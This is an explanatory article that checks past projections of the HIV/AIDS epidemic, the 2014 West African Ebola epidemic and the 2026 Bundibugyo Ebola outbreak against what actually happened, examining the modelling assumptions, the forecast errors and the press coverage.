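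The demographer John Bongaarts replied with a more detailed simulation, in which population growth slowed but stayed positive. The main disagreement was over what share of adults would be infected when the epidemic leveled off. If everyone has a similar number of sexual partners, the virus can keep spreading until most adults have it. If a minority have many partners and most people have few, it spreads quickly through that minority and then much more slowly through everyone else.

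Bongaarts was right that Africa's population would keep growing, because birth rates were high enough to outweigh deaths from AIDS. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 500 million people in 1990 and has more than 1.2 billion now. The population of Botswana, where about a quarter of adults were infected at the epidemic's peak, has nearly doubled since 1990.

Malawi is one of the few countries where researchers have checked a full set of projections against what happened. *Comparison of Projected and Actual Outcomes of the HIV/AIDS Epidemic in Malawi* tested projections for 2000 that were made in the early 1990s. The original high scenario had 18.75 per cent of people over 15 infected, and the low one had 10.1 per cent. The outcome was about 11.8 per cent, much nearer the low scenario. After the researchers adjusted the projections, the scenarios became 13.9 and 5.2 per cent, which put the outcome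 nearer the high one. With or without the adjustment, the high scenario's figures for yearly AIDS deaths, orphans and tuberculosis patients were close to the official estimates, and so was the projected population, which kept growing.

In several African countries, life expectancy fell much further than some public health specialists had forecast. They had expected it to fall slightly by 2000 in the worst-affected populations, instead of rising from 50 to 60 years. By United Nations estimates, life expectancy in Zimbabwe dropped from about 60 years in the late 1980s to about 45 in the early 2000s, and in South Africa it fell by roughly a decade. Populations could still grow despite these losses because AIDS killed mostly young adults, many of whom already had children. Life expectancy had recovered in the hardest-hit countries by the end of 2024, according to a UNAIDS report quoted in Drug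 Policy Facts' *Global AIDS Update 2024*.

### Would governments fall?

In January 2000 the UN Security Council debated AIDS in Africa, the first time it had treated a disease as a threat to peace. The fear was that AIDS would kill soldiers, police officers, teachers and civil servants faster than governments could replace them, and that a generation of orphans would grow up poor and easy for gangs or militias to recruit. This fear had some basis, since a large share of the soldiers in some armies carried the virus.

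The most specific forecast came two years later from the National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the American government. In *The Next Wave of HIV/AIDS* (2002), the council predicted that five large countries would together have 50 to 75 million infected people by 2010. UNAIDS now estimates that 32.5 million people worldwide were infected that year. The table compares the council's forecasts, in millions, with the number of people living with HIV in each country's entire region in 2025.

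| Country | Forecast for 2010 | Living with HIV in the whole region, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 20–25 | 7.1 (Asia and the Pacific) |
| China | 10–15 | 7.1 (Asia and the Pacific) |
| Nigeria | 10–15 | 5.2 (western and central Africa) |
| Ethiopia | 7–10 | 21.1 (eastern and southern Africa) |
| Russia | 5–8 | 2.0 (eastern Europe and central Asia) |

The council predicted that India and China together would have at least four times as many infected people as UNAIDS now finds in all of Asia and the Pacific. Ethiopia has under a million people with HIV, which is also fewer than the council predicted. Its region has more than the council predicted for Ethiopia, but only because the region includes South Africa and its neighbours. Some epidemiologists also overestimated the spread of HIV in Asia, thinking in the 1990s that the continent might have more infected people than any other by 2000.

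The council assumed that the virus would keep moving from sex workers and drug users into the general population, as it had in southern Africa. This mostly did not happen in Asia and Russia. The council's political forecasts were milder than its numerical ones. It expected serious damage in Nigeria and Ethiopia, including to their armies and governments, but thought India and China were populous enough to absorb the losses.

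No African government collapsed because of AIDS. Alex de Waal, a British writer on African politics, tried to explain why in *AIDS and Power* (2006). In 2003 he and the economist Alan Whiteside had warned of a "new variant famine" in southern Africa, in which AIDS would leave farming families with too few workers to recover from a drought. In the book, he argued that governments had managed the epidemic much as they managed other threats to their power. Voters ranked jobs and food above AIDS. Foreign donors paid for much of the response, and most activists wanted their governments to provide medicine and were not trying to replace them.

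South Africa's experience supports this explanation. President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and delayed treatment in the public health service while hundreds of thousands of South Africans were dying every year. In 2004 his party won more than two-thirds of the vote.

Treatment is unlikely to be the main reason these governments survived, although de Waal's subtitle, *Why There Is No Political Crisis – Yet*, left open the possibility that it arrived just in time to rescue them. Deaths peaked in 2004, and six years later only 24 per cent of people with HIV were receiving treatment, according to UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026), so governments got through the worst years largely without it. Smil judged that AIDS could change the course of world history only if new, more virulent strains struck large shares of the population outside sub-Saharan Africa, which has not happened.

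### Why UNAIDS cut its estimate in 2007

In late 2006 UNAIDS estimated that 39.5 million people were living with HIV and that 2.9 million had died that year, figures reported in Fox News' *U.N. Says Global HIV Epidemic Is Growing*. A year later it lowered its estimate of the number living with HIV in 2006 to 32.7 million. India accounted for almost half of the reduction of nearly seven million.

The old numbers came mainly from clinics for pregnant women, which tested leftover blood samples. This was cheap and useful for tracking trends, but it was a poor way to estimate how many people in a whole country had HIV. Almost all pregnant women have recently had sex without a condom, and many of the clinics were in towns, where HIV was more common. Officials had to guess from these samples how many men and villagers were infected. In India they also relied on large public hospitals, whose patients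 were more likely than other people to carry the virus.

WHO's Epimodel program, described in *Modelling HIV/AIDS epidemics in sub-Saharan Africa using seroprevalence data from antenatal clinics*, started from the share of people infected in one year. It then reconstructed the infections in every other year, using assumptions about when the epidemic had begun and how quickly infected people became ill. If the starting share was a fifth too high, the estimates of infections and deaths would be too high as well.

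From about 2001, survey teams visited randomly chosen households and asked the adults for blood samples. They usually found less HIV than the clinics had. Household surveys can underestimate HIV rates if people who refuse a test or are away from home are more likely to be infected, but this bias was too small to explain the difference.

James Chin, by then retired from WHO, had accused UNAIDS of exaggeration earlier in 2007, in *The AIDS Pandemic: The Collision of Epidemiology with Political Correctness*. Chin argued that the agency had accepted inflated numbers and sustained fears that HIV would spread through the general population, partly to raise money and partly to avoid stigmatising the groups most at risk. Chin thought too few people outside Africa had several sexual partners at the same time for HIV to spread that way. UNAIDS replied that it had used the best data available and revised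 its figures when better data arrived.

Both were partly right. UNAIDS had been lowering its estimates for individual countries as the surveys came in, which makes a plan to deceive unlikely. And the forecast that most underestimated the epidemic was the Delphi projection that Chin had helped to write. But the agency had been much too sure of its numbers. For 2005 UNAIDS/WHO had estimated 3.1 million deaths, with a range of 2.8 to 3.6 million. Today's best estimate for the worst year of the epidemic is 2.1 million, well below that range. Chin was also largely right about Asia. In 2008 Kevin De Cock, the head of WHO's AIDS department, conceded that a general epidemic among heterosexuals outside Africa had become very unlikely.

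### Treatment, and the forecasts about the cuts of 2025

Doctors in rich countries began to prescribe effective combinations of antiretroviral drugs in 1996, but most Africans had to wait until the mid-2000s, when prices had fallen and foreign aid had risen. Between 2010 and 2025, the number of people on treatment worldwide rose from 7.6 million to 32.1 million, and yearly AIDS deaths fell from 1.3 million to 570,000.

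Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on HIV/AIDS* says treatment saves nearly two million lives a year, although the description of its chart says "over a million". Such figures come from modelling what would have happened without the drugs. A rough calculation supports the lower figure. If untreated people live for about ten years after infection, most of those who would have died in 2025 caught the virus around 2015, when there were 1.8 million new infections. Only 570,000 people died in 2025, so treatment prevented roughly 1.2 million deaths that year. This doesn't count the infections that treatment prevents, since people whose treatment suppresses the virus almost never pass it on.

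It also means deaths would have begun to fall after about 2004 even without treatment, because new infections had peaked ten years earlier. Treatment made them fall much faster.

Most of these programmes depended on foreign money, above all from PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme that President George W. Bush started in 2003. After the United States froze its foreign aid in early 2025, Debra ten Brink and colleagues projected in *The Lancet HIV* that cuts would cause 4.4 to 10.8 million additional infections and 0.8 to 2.9 million additional deaths by 2030, depending on how much aid disappeared and whether anything replaced it. UNAIDS warned of 6 million additional infections and 4 million additional deaths by 2029 if the services that PEPFAR supported collapsed.

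The UNAIDS figure implies an average of 800,000 extra deaths a year, which would have more than doubled the toll. Deaths fell from 600,000 to 570,000 in 2025, but this does not refute the projection, because the services did not collapse. American funding dropped by 26 per cent and total international funding by 18 per cent, according to Tuoi Tre News' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress* (2026). Affected countries put in more of their own money, so the total available in low- and middle-income countries shrank by only about 6 per cent. Governments protected treatment first, and the number of people receiving it still rose by 2.7 per cent, compared with the usual 4 per cent.

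Prevention did much worse. In 62 countries that sent early data to UNAIDS, the number of people taking drugs to prevent infection fell by 38 per cent. Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026) reports that programmes handed out 2.7 billion condoms instead of 3 billion, and performed 53 per cent fewer of the circumcisions that lower men's risk. Testing for advanced HIV disease dropped by 35 per cent across six countries, so doctors will find some dangerously ill patients too late.

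UNAIDS estimates that new infections nevertheless fell in 2025, from 1.3 to 1.2 million. It is too early to rely much on this estimate, because nobody counts infections as they happen and the agency acknowledges that its estimates do not capture the full effect of the cuts. Some of those effects also take longer to appear than others. People who stop treatment can fall ill within months or a few years, but most people who caught the virus in 2025 because a prevention programme had closed would not develop AIDS until the 2030s, even without treatment.

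In July 2026, UNAIDS warned in *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) that more than 3 million people could become infected by 2030 without urgent action. This is probably the number of infections the world could avoid, not the total, because at the present rate the world will pass 3 million new infections during 2028. In November, UNAIDS estimated in *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) that meeting the UN's new targets would mean 3.2 million fewer infections and 1.3 million fewer deaths by 2030.

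A new drug could make outcomes better than these projections. Lenacapavir, an injection that protects people from HIV for six months, had reached about 6,000 people in five African countries by the end of March 2026 and 175,000 in nine countries by October. From 2027, cheap versions should cost $40 per person a year in eligible poorer countries, but people will get them only if there are still clinics and outreach workers to deliver them.

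## What was projected for Ebola in 2014, and what happened?

In September 2014 the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases of Ebola by 20 January 2015. Doctors had reported about 18,500 by then. The epidemic, which also affected Guinea, ended in June 2016. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* gives the totals as 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths. It was still by far the deadliest Ebola epidemic on record.

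### The virus and its reputation

The American writer Richard Preston did more than anyone to make Ebola famous. His bestseller *The Hot Zone* (1994) described an outbreak among imported monkeys in Reston, Virginia, near Washington. Preston wrote that the virus could turn a human body into "a digested slime of virus particles". He pointed out that such viruses were within a day's flight of every city on earth, and suggested that the planet might be defending itself against humans. In the film *Outbreak*, released in March 1995, a similar virus starts to spread through the air and the army prepares to bomb a Californian town. That May, an Ebola outbreak in Kikwit, a city of 400,000 people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made the news.

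The real outbreaks were much smaller than these stories implied. Honigsbaum reports that the Reston virus infected four workers but made none of them ill, and that the Kikwit outbreak killed 254 of the 315 people infected. All known Ebola outbreaks before 2013 had together killed about 1,600 people. According to NEJM Journal Watch, doctors in West Africa reported unexplained bleeding in only a fifth of patients, fewer than readers might have supposed.

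Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill, or with the bodies of people who have died of it. It mainly endangers relatives, health workers and mourners who wash the dead. *Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014) reported that each West African patient infected between 1.2 and 2.2 others on average, compared with 12 to 18 for measles. Isolating patients and burying the dead safely can therefore stop an outbreak without a vaccine, but in 2014 most patients were at home.

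Many people feared that the virus would change and start to spread through the air, which never happened. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm raised this possibility in the *New York Times* that September. CDC's *Questions and Answers* on its projection said the agency's model gave no evidence that the virus was spreading differently than in past outbreaks. This was weak reassurance, because a model fitted to case counts can't show how people caught the virus. Better evidence came from Dallas, where Thomas Eric Duncan fell ill after flying in from Liberia. He infected two hospital nurses but none of the people who had shared an apartment with him while he was sick.

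Officials had at first underestimated the outbreak. When Guinea announced it in March 2014, the WHO spokesman Gregory Hartl tweeted that there had "never been an Ebola outbreak larger than a couple of hundred cases". This was untrue, since the Kikwit outbreak had 315 cases and the one in Gulu, Uganda, had 425. Guinea's health minister then told officials to record only laboratory-confirmed cases, and many patients hid from the treatment units. Reported cases fell in April, and many experts thought the danger had passed.

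### How the CDC reached 1.4 million

In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues built their projection in a spreadsheet, using case reports up to late August. They assumed people fell ill about six days after infection and were then infectious for six days. In their model, the number of people a patient infected depended on where the patient was.

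| Where the patient was | People infected per patient | Share of patients in Liberia, late August | Share in the scenario where the epidemic ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.12 | 10% | 25% |
| Home or community, with precautions and safe burial | 0.18 | 8% | 45% |
| Home, without effective isolation | 1.8 | 82% | 30% |

Weighting the groups by their size gives a reproduction number of about 1.5 in late August. Meltzer's team adjusted these values and the number of infected travellers until the curve matched the reported cases, judging the match by eye. They had not measured the values in West Africa. The model was then fairly accurate for two weeks. It was 9 per cent too high for Liberia on 9 September and 7 per cent too low for Sierra Leone on 13 September.

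To project further, they assumed that nobody would add to the response and that communities would not change their behaviour. Reported cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days and would reach 8,000 by 30 September. At that rate, they would double between five and six more times in the 112 days to 20 January, reaching about 390,000. The team projected a higher figure, 550,000, because cases in Liberia were doubling faster than in Sierra Leone and made up a growing share of the total.

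The increase from 550,000 to 1.4 million depended on an estimate of hospital beds in use on a single day. Under the model, Ebola patients in Liberia would have been using 143 beds on 28 August, but experts put the number at 320. Meltzer's team inferred that the official count was missing many cases and multiplied it by 2.5. The bed figures give a ratio of only 2.2, which would have made the total about 1.2 million. The team also applied this Liberian correction to Sierra Leone and kept it constant until January. In *Questions and Answers* (2015), published that month, CDC lowered the factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2 for Sierra Leone after consulting experts about conditions at the time.

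At its slower rate of growth, Sierra Leone would have had fewer than 30,000 of the 550,000 reported cases. Nearly all the rest would have been in Liberia. With the correction, almost a third of Liberia's 4.3 million people would have caught Ebola by January.

In one scenario in the same paper, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if 70 per cent of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere by late December. Tom Frieden, the CDC's director, told reporters that cases would then fall "almost as rapidly as they rose" (Healio, 2014). The epidemic would shrink because the shares in the last column of the table lower the reproduction number to about 0.65. By the same arithmetic, isolating about half of all patients would stop growth.

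Meltzer's team also calculated how delay would affect the number of cases in Liberia. If treatment units began to expand on 23 September and held 70 per cent of patients by late December, reported cases would peak at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178. With a two-month delay, there would be 10,184 new cases on 20 January, and the daily number would still be rising.

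The 1.4 million figure was a scenario projection, though newspapers called it a worst case. A true worst case would have been higher, since the calculation left out Guinea and any spread to other countries. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to project only about three months ahead, but their own projection ran for almost five. That is a long time for Ebola, which, unlike AIDS, can pass through about ten generations of patients in five months.

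### The shorter forecast from WHO

WHO published its own projection on the same day. The WHO Ebola Response Team (2014), in *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa*, expected 5,740 confirmed and probable cases in Guinea, 9,890 in Liberia and 5,000 in Sierra Leone by 2 November if control measures did not change. These add up to 20,630.

This projection looked far more moderate than the CDC's, mainly because it stopped eleven weeks earlier. Christopher Dye, a co-author, said that continuing to 2 January would put the total "into hundreds of thousands", according to Medical Xpress (2014). He also feared that Ebola might become a more or less permanent human disease. But in a report carried by the Daily Herald, he compared epidemic forecasting to weather forecasting, which works for a few days and becomes very difficult over weeks or months.

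WHO had counted 13,567 cases by 31 October, so its forecast was about 50 per cent too high. The forecast was nearly right for Sierra Leone, but for Guinea it was more than three times the actual count of about 1,700. The next table compares both agencies' projections with the outcomes. The January count, from *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, is for 12 January, eight days before the CDC's target date.

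| Projection | Place and date | Projected cases | Outcome | Projected ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltzer and colleagues, reported cases | Liberia and Sierra Leone, 30 September 2014 | 8,000 | about 6,000 | 1.3 |
| WHO Ebola Response Team | Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, 2 November 2014 | 20,630 | about 13,600 | 1.5 |
| Meltzer and colleagues, reported cases | Liberia and Sierra Leone, 20 January 2015 | 550,000 | about 18,500 | 30 |
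| Meltzer and colleagues, all cases | Liberia and Sierra Leone, 20 January 2015 | 1.4 million | about 33,000 (estimate) | 43 |

The estimate of 33,000 comes from applying the CDC's revised correction factors to the reported cases. Even the final count, which includes Guinea and another year and a half of the epidemic, is one nineteenth of 550,000.

The CDC did not project deaths. WHO's team found that 71 per cent of patients with a known outcome had died. At that rate, 1.4 million cases would have meant about a million deaths. The final figures give a case fatality ratio of 40 per cent, but they include suspected cases and patients with no recorded outcome, so they probably understate how deadly the disease was.

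By the end of September, the CDC's projection was already a third too high, although most of the foreign treatment units had not opened yet. Liberians had begun to isolate patients, avoid contact and change their funerals. The CDC had assumed no such changes and no additional foreign aid, but one would expect people to change their behaviour when they could see their neighbours dying.

### What the reviews found

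Most other modellers overshot as well. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 published studies. Of the 22 forecasts in these studies that assumed no new response, 18 were too high. The average percentage error rose by 29 per cent for each additional week a forecast looked ahead. If that increase compounds, looking ten weeks further ahead multiplies the error about thirteenfold. Each week modellers waited before forecasting reduced the error by 14 per cent.

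The largest difference was between models that let growth continue unchecked and models that restrained it, whose forecasts had 90 per cent less error. Some modellers restrained growth by making transmission decline over time, and others by assuming that people mixed mainly with those nearby. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from a small number of forecasts of a single epidemic.

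Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, used one of the simplest such models, a logistic curve:

new cases per day = rC(1 − C/K)

C is the number of cases so far, r is the initial growth rate and K is the final size of the epidemic. When C is small, cases grow almost exponentially. When C reaches half of K, the growth rate is half of r, and when C reaches K, the epidemic is over. The formula does not include the cause of the slowdown, which could be treatment units, safer funerals or fear.

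Chowell's team fitted this logistic curve to Liberian case counts and predicted a total of about 5,000 reported cases, with a range of 4,574 to 5,445. Joseph Lewnard's group had projected that, without further action, 27 per cent of the population of greater Monrovia, the capital, would catch Ebola. Chowell was right that growth was ending, but Liberia eventually reported more than 10,000 cases, twice the prediction. That error was still far smaller than the CDC's. For Guinea and Sierra Leone, the predicted total kept rising as new reports arrived. Bregman and Langmuir's forecast that AIDS had peaked in 1988 had a similar weakness, because it also used a curve that was bound to level off.

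Some modellers were also much too sure of their results. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) tested a common method on simulated epidemics with known reproduction numbers. The method fits a model with no element of chance to the running total of cases. A running total looks smooth, but each day's figure includes the errors from all previous days, so the data seem more precise than they are. The method's ranges should have contained the true reproduction number 99 per cent of the time, but did so only about 25 per cent of the time.

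King told Akst, in *Study*, that the Ebola predictions were wrong because of inappropriate methods as well as the successful response. His simulations show why the methods made the ranges too narrow, but the estimates of the reproduction number were about right on average, so the methods can't explain why 18 of 22 forecasts erred in the same direction. The assumption that nothing would change explains that better.

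Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian (2020) reviewed 35 Ebola predictions in *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions*. They found that 25 overestimated deaths and only 13 came within 50 per cent of the true number. Of the 12 predictions that assumed no intervention, 11 were too high. The other 23 were more evenly split, with 14 too high and nine too low. Some of the remaining excess may come from the review itself. Most of the studies had predicted only cases, and where a study gave no fatality rate, Nadella's team assumed that half the patients would die. Applied to the final case count, that assumption would overstate the recorded deaths by about a quarter.

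Short-term forecasts could also be too high. On 7 October, Alessandro Vespignani and his collaborators projected between 6,900 and 34,400 cases in Liberia by 24 October. By 25 October, WHO had counted 6,535, fewer than the low end of that range. Vespignani told Butler that the model was a worst-case scenario in which containment failed.

### Was the CDC's number misleading?

Peter Piot, who helped discover Ebola and later led UNAIDS, thought the CDC's number was "not a useful estimate". In the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate of 1.4 million* (2014), Piot argued that nobody could predict cases four months ahead and that it was wrong to assume the response would achieve nothing. Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist at the school, said that a single number could not convey so much uncertainty, even with caveats.

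CDC officials had not presented the projection as the likely outcome. On the day they released it, Frieden said he was "confident the most dire projections are not going to come to pass", The Durango Herald reported. He said the purpose was to show the consequences of inaction, according to Weintraub (2014). Meltzer later defended the projection in Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, saying policy makers needed to know "we could see millions of people infected with Ebola".

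Much of the press gave the number more prominence than the condition attached to it. The New York Times first used the headline *Ebola Cases Could Reach 1.4 Million in 4 Months, C.D.C. Estimates* (2014), but about five hours later replaced it with one that mentioned both best and worst outcomes. The Columbia Journalism Review complained that a Wall Street Journal video referred to the "potential meltdown" of a continent. It also pointed out that cases by late September were nowhere near the projected 21,000, but that projection included unreported cases, so the fair comparison was with the projection of 8,000 reported cases.

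The CDC stated its assumptions openly and wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once governments carried out their plans. The 1.4 million figure assumed no further intervention, which made it a poor forecast. That assumption was already out of date, because the United States had announced a week before the paper appeared that it would send 3,000 troops and build treatment units.

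The CDC's estimate of the effect of delay was a better argument for acting quickly, because governments could still choose when to start. Its absolute numbers were also much too high. The CDC projected that even with an immediate start, Liberia alone would reach 1,335 reported cases a day, but WHO's count for all of West Africa rose by only about 200 a day between late September and the end of October. The CDC was right, though, that while cases were still doubling every few weeks, each month's delay would make the epidemic much harder to stop.

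## How have forecasts of the 2026 Ebola outbreak fared?

The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026. By 2 December laboratories in Congo had confirmed 12,550 cases, and 6,209 of those patients had died, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014–16 was larger.

Several forecasts from June and July were far too low, but the CDC's projection appears to have been too high. It gave a 65 per cent chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August if health workers isolated only a fifth of patients. Laboratories had confirmed about 5,500 cases by that date. The projection also included untested cases, so the real gap is much smaller.

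### A virus without a vaccine

Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire ebolavirus that struck West Africa, is causing the outbreak. Scientists first identified it during an outbreak in Uganda in 2007–08. Neither the approved Ebola vaccine nor any licensed drug targets it, as *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* explains. Health workers therefore have to control the outbreak by finding and isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely.

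Forecasts of the outbreak started late. The earliest documented symptoms date to 24 April, according to Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*. WHO heard on 5 May about a deadly illness in Mongbwalu, in the north-eastern province of Ituri, but the national laboratory did not detect the virus until 14 May. Many local laboratories had tests designed mainly for the Zaire virus, which may have contributed to the delay, according to Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*.

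Armed conflict has also driven people from their homes and kept health workers out of some areas. In the eight weeks before WHO's December bulletin, contact tracers followed up 79 to 84 per cent of known contacts each week, against a target of 95 per cent.

The counts in this table are for Congo and come from WHO, except those for 14 July and 22 August. Mwenebitu's team took the July counts from government reports. The August counts come from *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), a bulletin by ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists.

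| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | Deaths as share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | 91 | 18% |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 38% |
| 12 August | 4,665 | 2,184 | 47% |
| 22 August | 5,514 | 2,642 | 48% |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 48% |
| 3 November | 10,668 | 5,198 | 49% |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 49% |

The early share of patients who had died was low partly because some patients in the June count died later. A projection of deaths based on that share would have been almost two-thirds too low, even with a perfect forecast of cases.

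The African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, compares the outbreak with the West African epidemic at the same stage. In early November the outbreak had twice as many cases and deaths, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC praises Kenya's Ebola response as model amid DR Congo concerns* (2026). Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026) reports that the ratio had fallen to 1.5 by week 28, in early December. If Africa CDC counts from the official announcements, week 28 in West Africa was early October 2014, when that epidemic was growing fast. The Congolese count has risen fairly steadily since early September, by 65 to 70 cases a day. The comparison is approximate because the West African totals included suspected cases and testing differed between the two epidemics.

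### How the CDC made its projection

The CDC published its projection on 5 June. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) used a branching process, a simulation that builds an epidemic one infection at a time.

Each simulation began with one person infected by an animal. The computer drew a random number of people for that person to infect, and a random delay before each infection. Those people infected others in the same way. The median R0 across the simulations was 2.51. A simulation stopped when a generation of patients infected nobody, or when it reached 5,000 deaths.

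To match the real outbreak, Mooring's team then kept only simulations in which the first death had occurred by 24 April and deaths had reached a chosen total by 24 May. Nobody knew the true total on that date, when officials had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so the team tried 50, 100 and 200, collecting 500 simulations for each. Assuming 50 deaths, the team estimated that the animal infection that started the outbreak most likely happened in mid to late February, nearly three months before anyone identified the virus.

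The team assumed that from 24 May health workers would isolate a fixed share of patients, on average two days after symptoms began, and that isolated patients would infect nobody. The simulations then ran for 90 days, to 22 August. The table gives the main results for 50 deaths.

| Share of patients isolated | Approximate Re | Simulations with at least 20,000 cases | Simulations with at least 4,000 deaths |
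|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1% | 3% |

The values of Re here are 2.51 multiplied by the share of patients who are not isolated. They are slightly too low, because patients could infect others before isolation. By this arithmetic, the outbreak would stop growing once health workers isolated about 60 per cent of patients. With 70 per cent isolated, 94 per cent of the simulations that started from 50 deaths stayed below 10,000 cases, but 42 per cent of those that started from 200 deaths reached 10,000.

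This projection was more careful than the CDC's 2014 projection of 1.4 million cases because it covered three months instead of almost five and gave probabilities for several levels of response. Jason Asher, who directs the CDC's forecasting centre, told reporters that "A scenario is not a forecast", according to the transcript in CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). The headline of ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026) included the condition "without urgent public health measures".

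But when reporters asked which scenario was closest to reality, Satish Pillai, who led the CDC's Ebola response, said that isolation was probably at the lower end. His answer made the 20 per cent scenario close to a forecast of what would happen if the response did not improve.

### Was the projection too high?

On 22 August the official count was 5,514, little more than a quarter of 20,000. But the simulations included every case, while the official count included only those confirmed by laboratories. If there were three cases for every confirmed one, the true total would be about 16,500. In the 20 per cent scenario, a fifth of the simulations ended with between 10,000 and 20,000 cases, and another 15 per cent ended with fewer. A total of 16,500 would therefore be lower than the likely outcomes in the CDC's model, but well within its range.

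Researchers had been trying to estimate the number of hidden cases since the first week. On 20 May, when laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Congo and two in Uganda, McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) estimated that 400 to 900 people in Congo had already fallen ill. One of their methods inferred the total from the two infected travellers in Uganda and data on how many people cross the border. The other used the 131 suspected deaths that officials had reported. If a third of patients die, 131 deaths imply nearly 400 patients, plus those who had fallen ill too recently to have died.

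Later estimates compared infections with confirmed cases. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a review by the European Union's disease agency, cites a model estimate of 2,321 to 8,011 infections as of 13 June, about 3 to 10 times the 782 that laboratories had confirmed. In July the head of WHO's emergencies programme said there were at least two to four times as many infections as confirmed cases, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Cases in DRC May Be Four Times Official Tally, Says Who* (2026).

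The most useful estimate came on 20 August, two days before the CDC's target date. Africa CDC said that health workers were detecting only 30 to 40 per cent of cases, and cited a modelled total of 10,000 to 15,000 (Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026)). At that detection rate, the count on 22 August implies 14,000 to 18,000 cases. A total of 20,000 would require at least 3.6 cases for every confirmed one, which is possible but higher than Africa CDC's estimate.

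The projection of deaths may have been closer. Officials had confirmed 2,642 deaths by the target date, and 69 per cent of the simulations in the 20 per cent scenario had at least 4,000. If there really were 16,500 cases, the true toll passed 4,000 as long as about a quarter of patients died, and about 32 per cent died in the 2007 outbreak. Many deaths are certainly missing from the records. Daily Sabah's *Ebola death toll in Congo far higher than official figures suggest* (2026) reports that gravediggers in Bunia, Ituri's capital, have buried far more people than the official Ebola figures can account for, though some of them may have died of other causes. Bundibugyo virus can also cause mild illness that nobody recognises as Ebola, which would lower the true fatality rate.

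It is harder to establish whether the 20 per cent condition held. The CDC's *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives no current figure for how many patients health workers isolated promptly, but it reports that 59 per cent of confirmed deaths in the three weeks to 21 August occurred outside treatment units. If health workers found at most 40 per cent of cases, they can't have isolated more than that.

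Confirmed cases doubled about every 25 days between 13 June and 22 August. If each generation of infections took about 15 days, as in West Africa, each patient was infecting about 1.5 others. If R0 was 2.51, as the CDC assumed, health workers would have had to isolate 40 per cent of patients, the most they could have managed, to bring Re down to 1.5. More likely, R0 was lower than that, or people were avoiding the sick and changing their funerals, or both.

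ECDC had noted in June that an analysis of the 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak in Congo found an R0 of only 1.37, and that the CDC's model left out changes in behaviour. Mooring and colleagues listed that omission as a limitation. Their main results started from 50 deaths. Starting from 100 raised the chance of at least 20,000 cases in the 20 per cent scenario to 76 per cent, so if 100 was the true number, the model overestimated growth by more than the main results suggest.

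The CDC's broader claim, that early isolation could keep an outbreak small, fits what happened in the neighbouring countries. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, and its outbreak was over by 27 August. Kenya, where the virus arrived in October, had found nine cases by early November, none of them after 19 October. In both countries, health workers had few chains of infection to trace and already knew which virus to look for.

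### The forecasts that were too low

By 8 June, nine forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, had estimated how many cases laboratories would confirm. Their median forecasts were 1,442 cases by 1 September and 3,680 by the end of the outbreak (Metaculus, *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak*, 2026). As of 6 June, WHO had counted 515 confirmed cases in Congo and 19 in Uganda.

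WHO reported 5,794 cases for 26 August and 6,757 for 7 September, so the count on 1 September was about 6,300. The Metaculus median would have been right only if cases had taken two months to double. The forecast for the whole outbreak failed even sooner, because the count passed 3,680 before mid-August.

These forecasters seem to have expected health workers to gain control much faster than they did. Their total of 3,680 cases was only slightly larger than that of Congo's worst previous Ebola epidemic, which had about 3,400 in 2018–20. That would have been a reasonable starting point, except that health workers had a vaccine in that epidemic. Nine people are too small a sample to show much about crowd forecasting in general, but another Metaculus forecast was also too low. It predicted 187 deaths by 31 May, and Africa CDC reported 301, which must have included suspected deaths.

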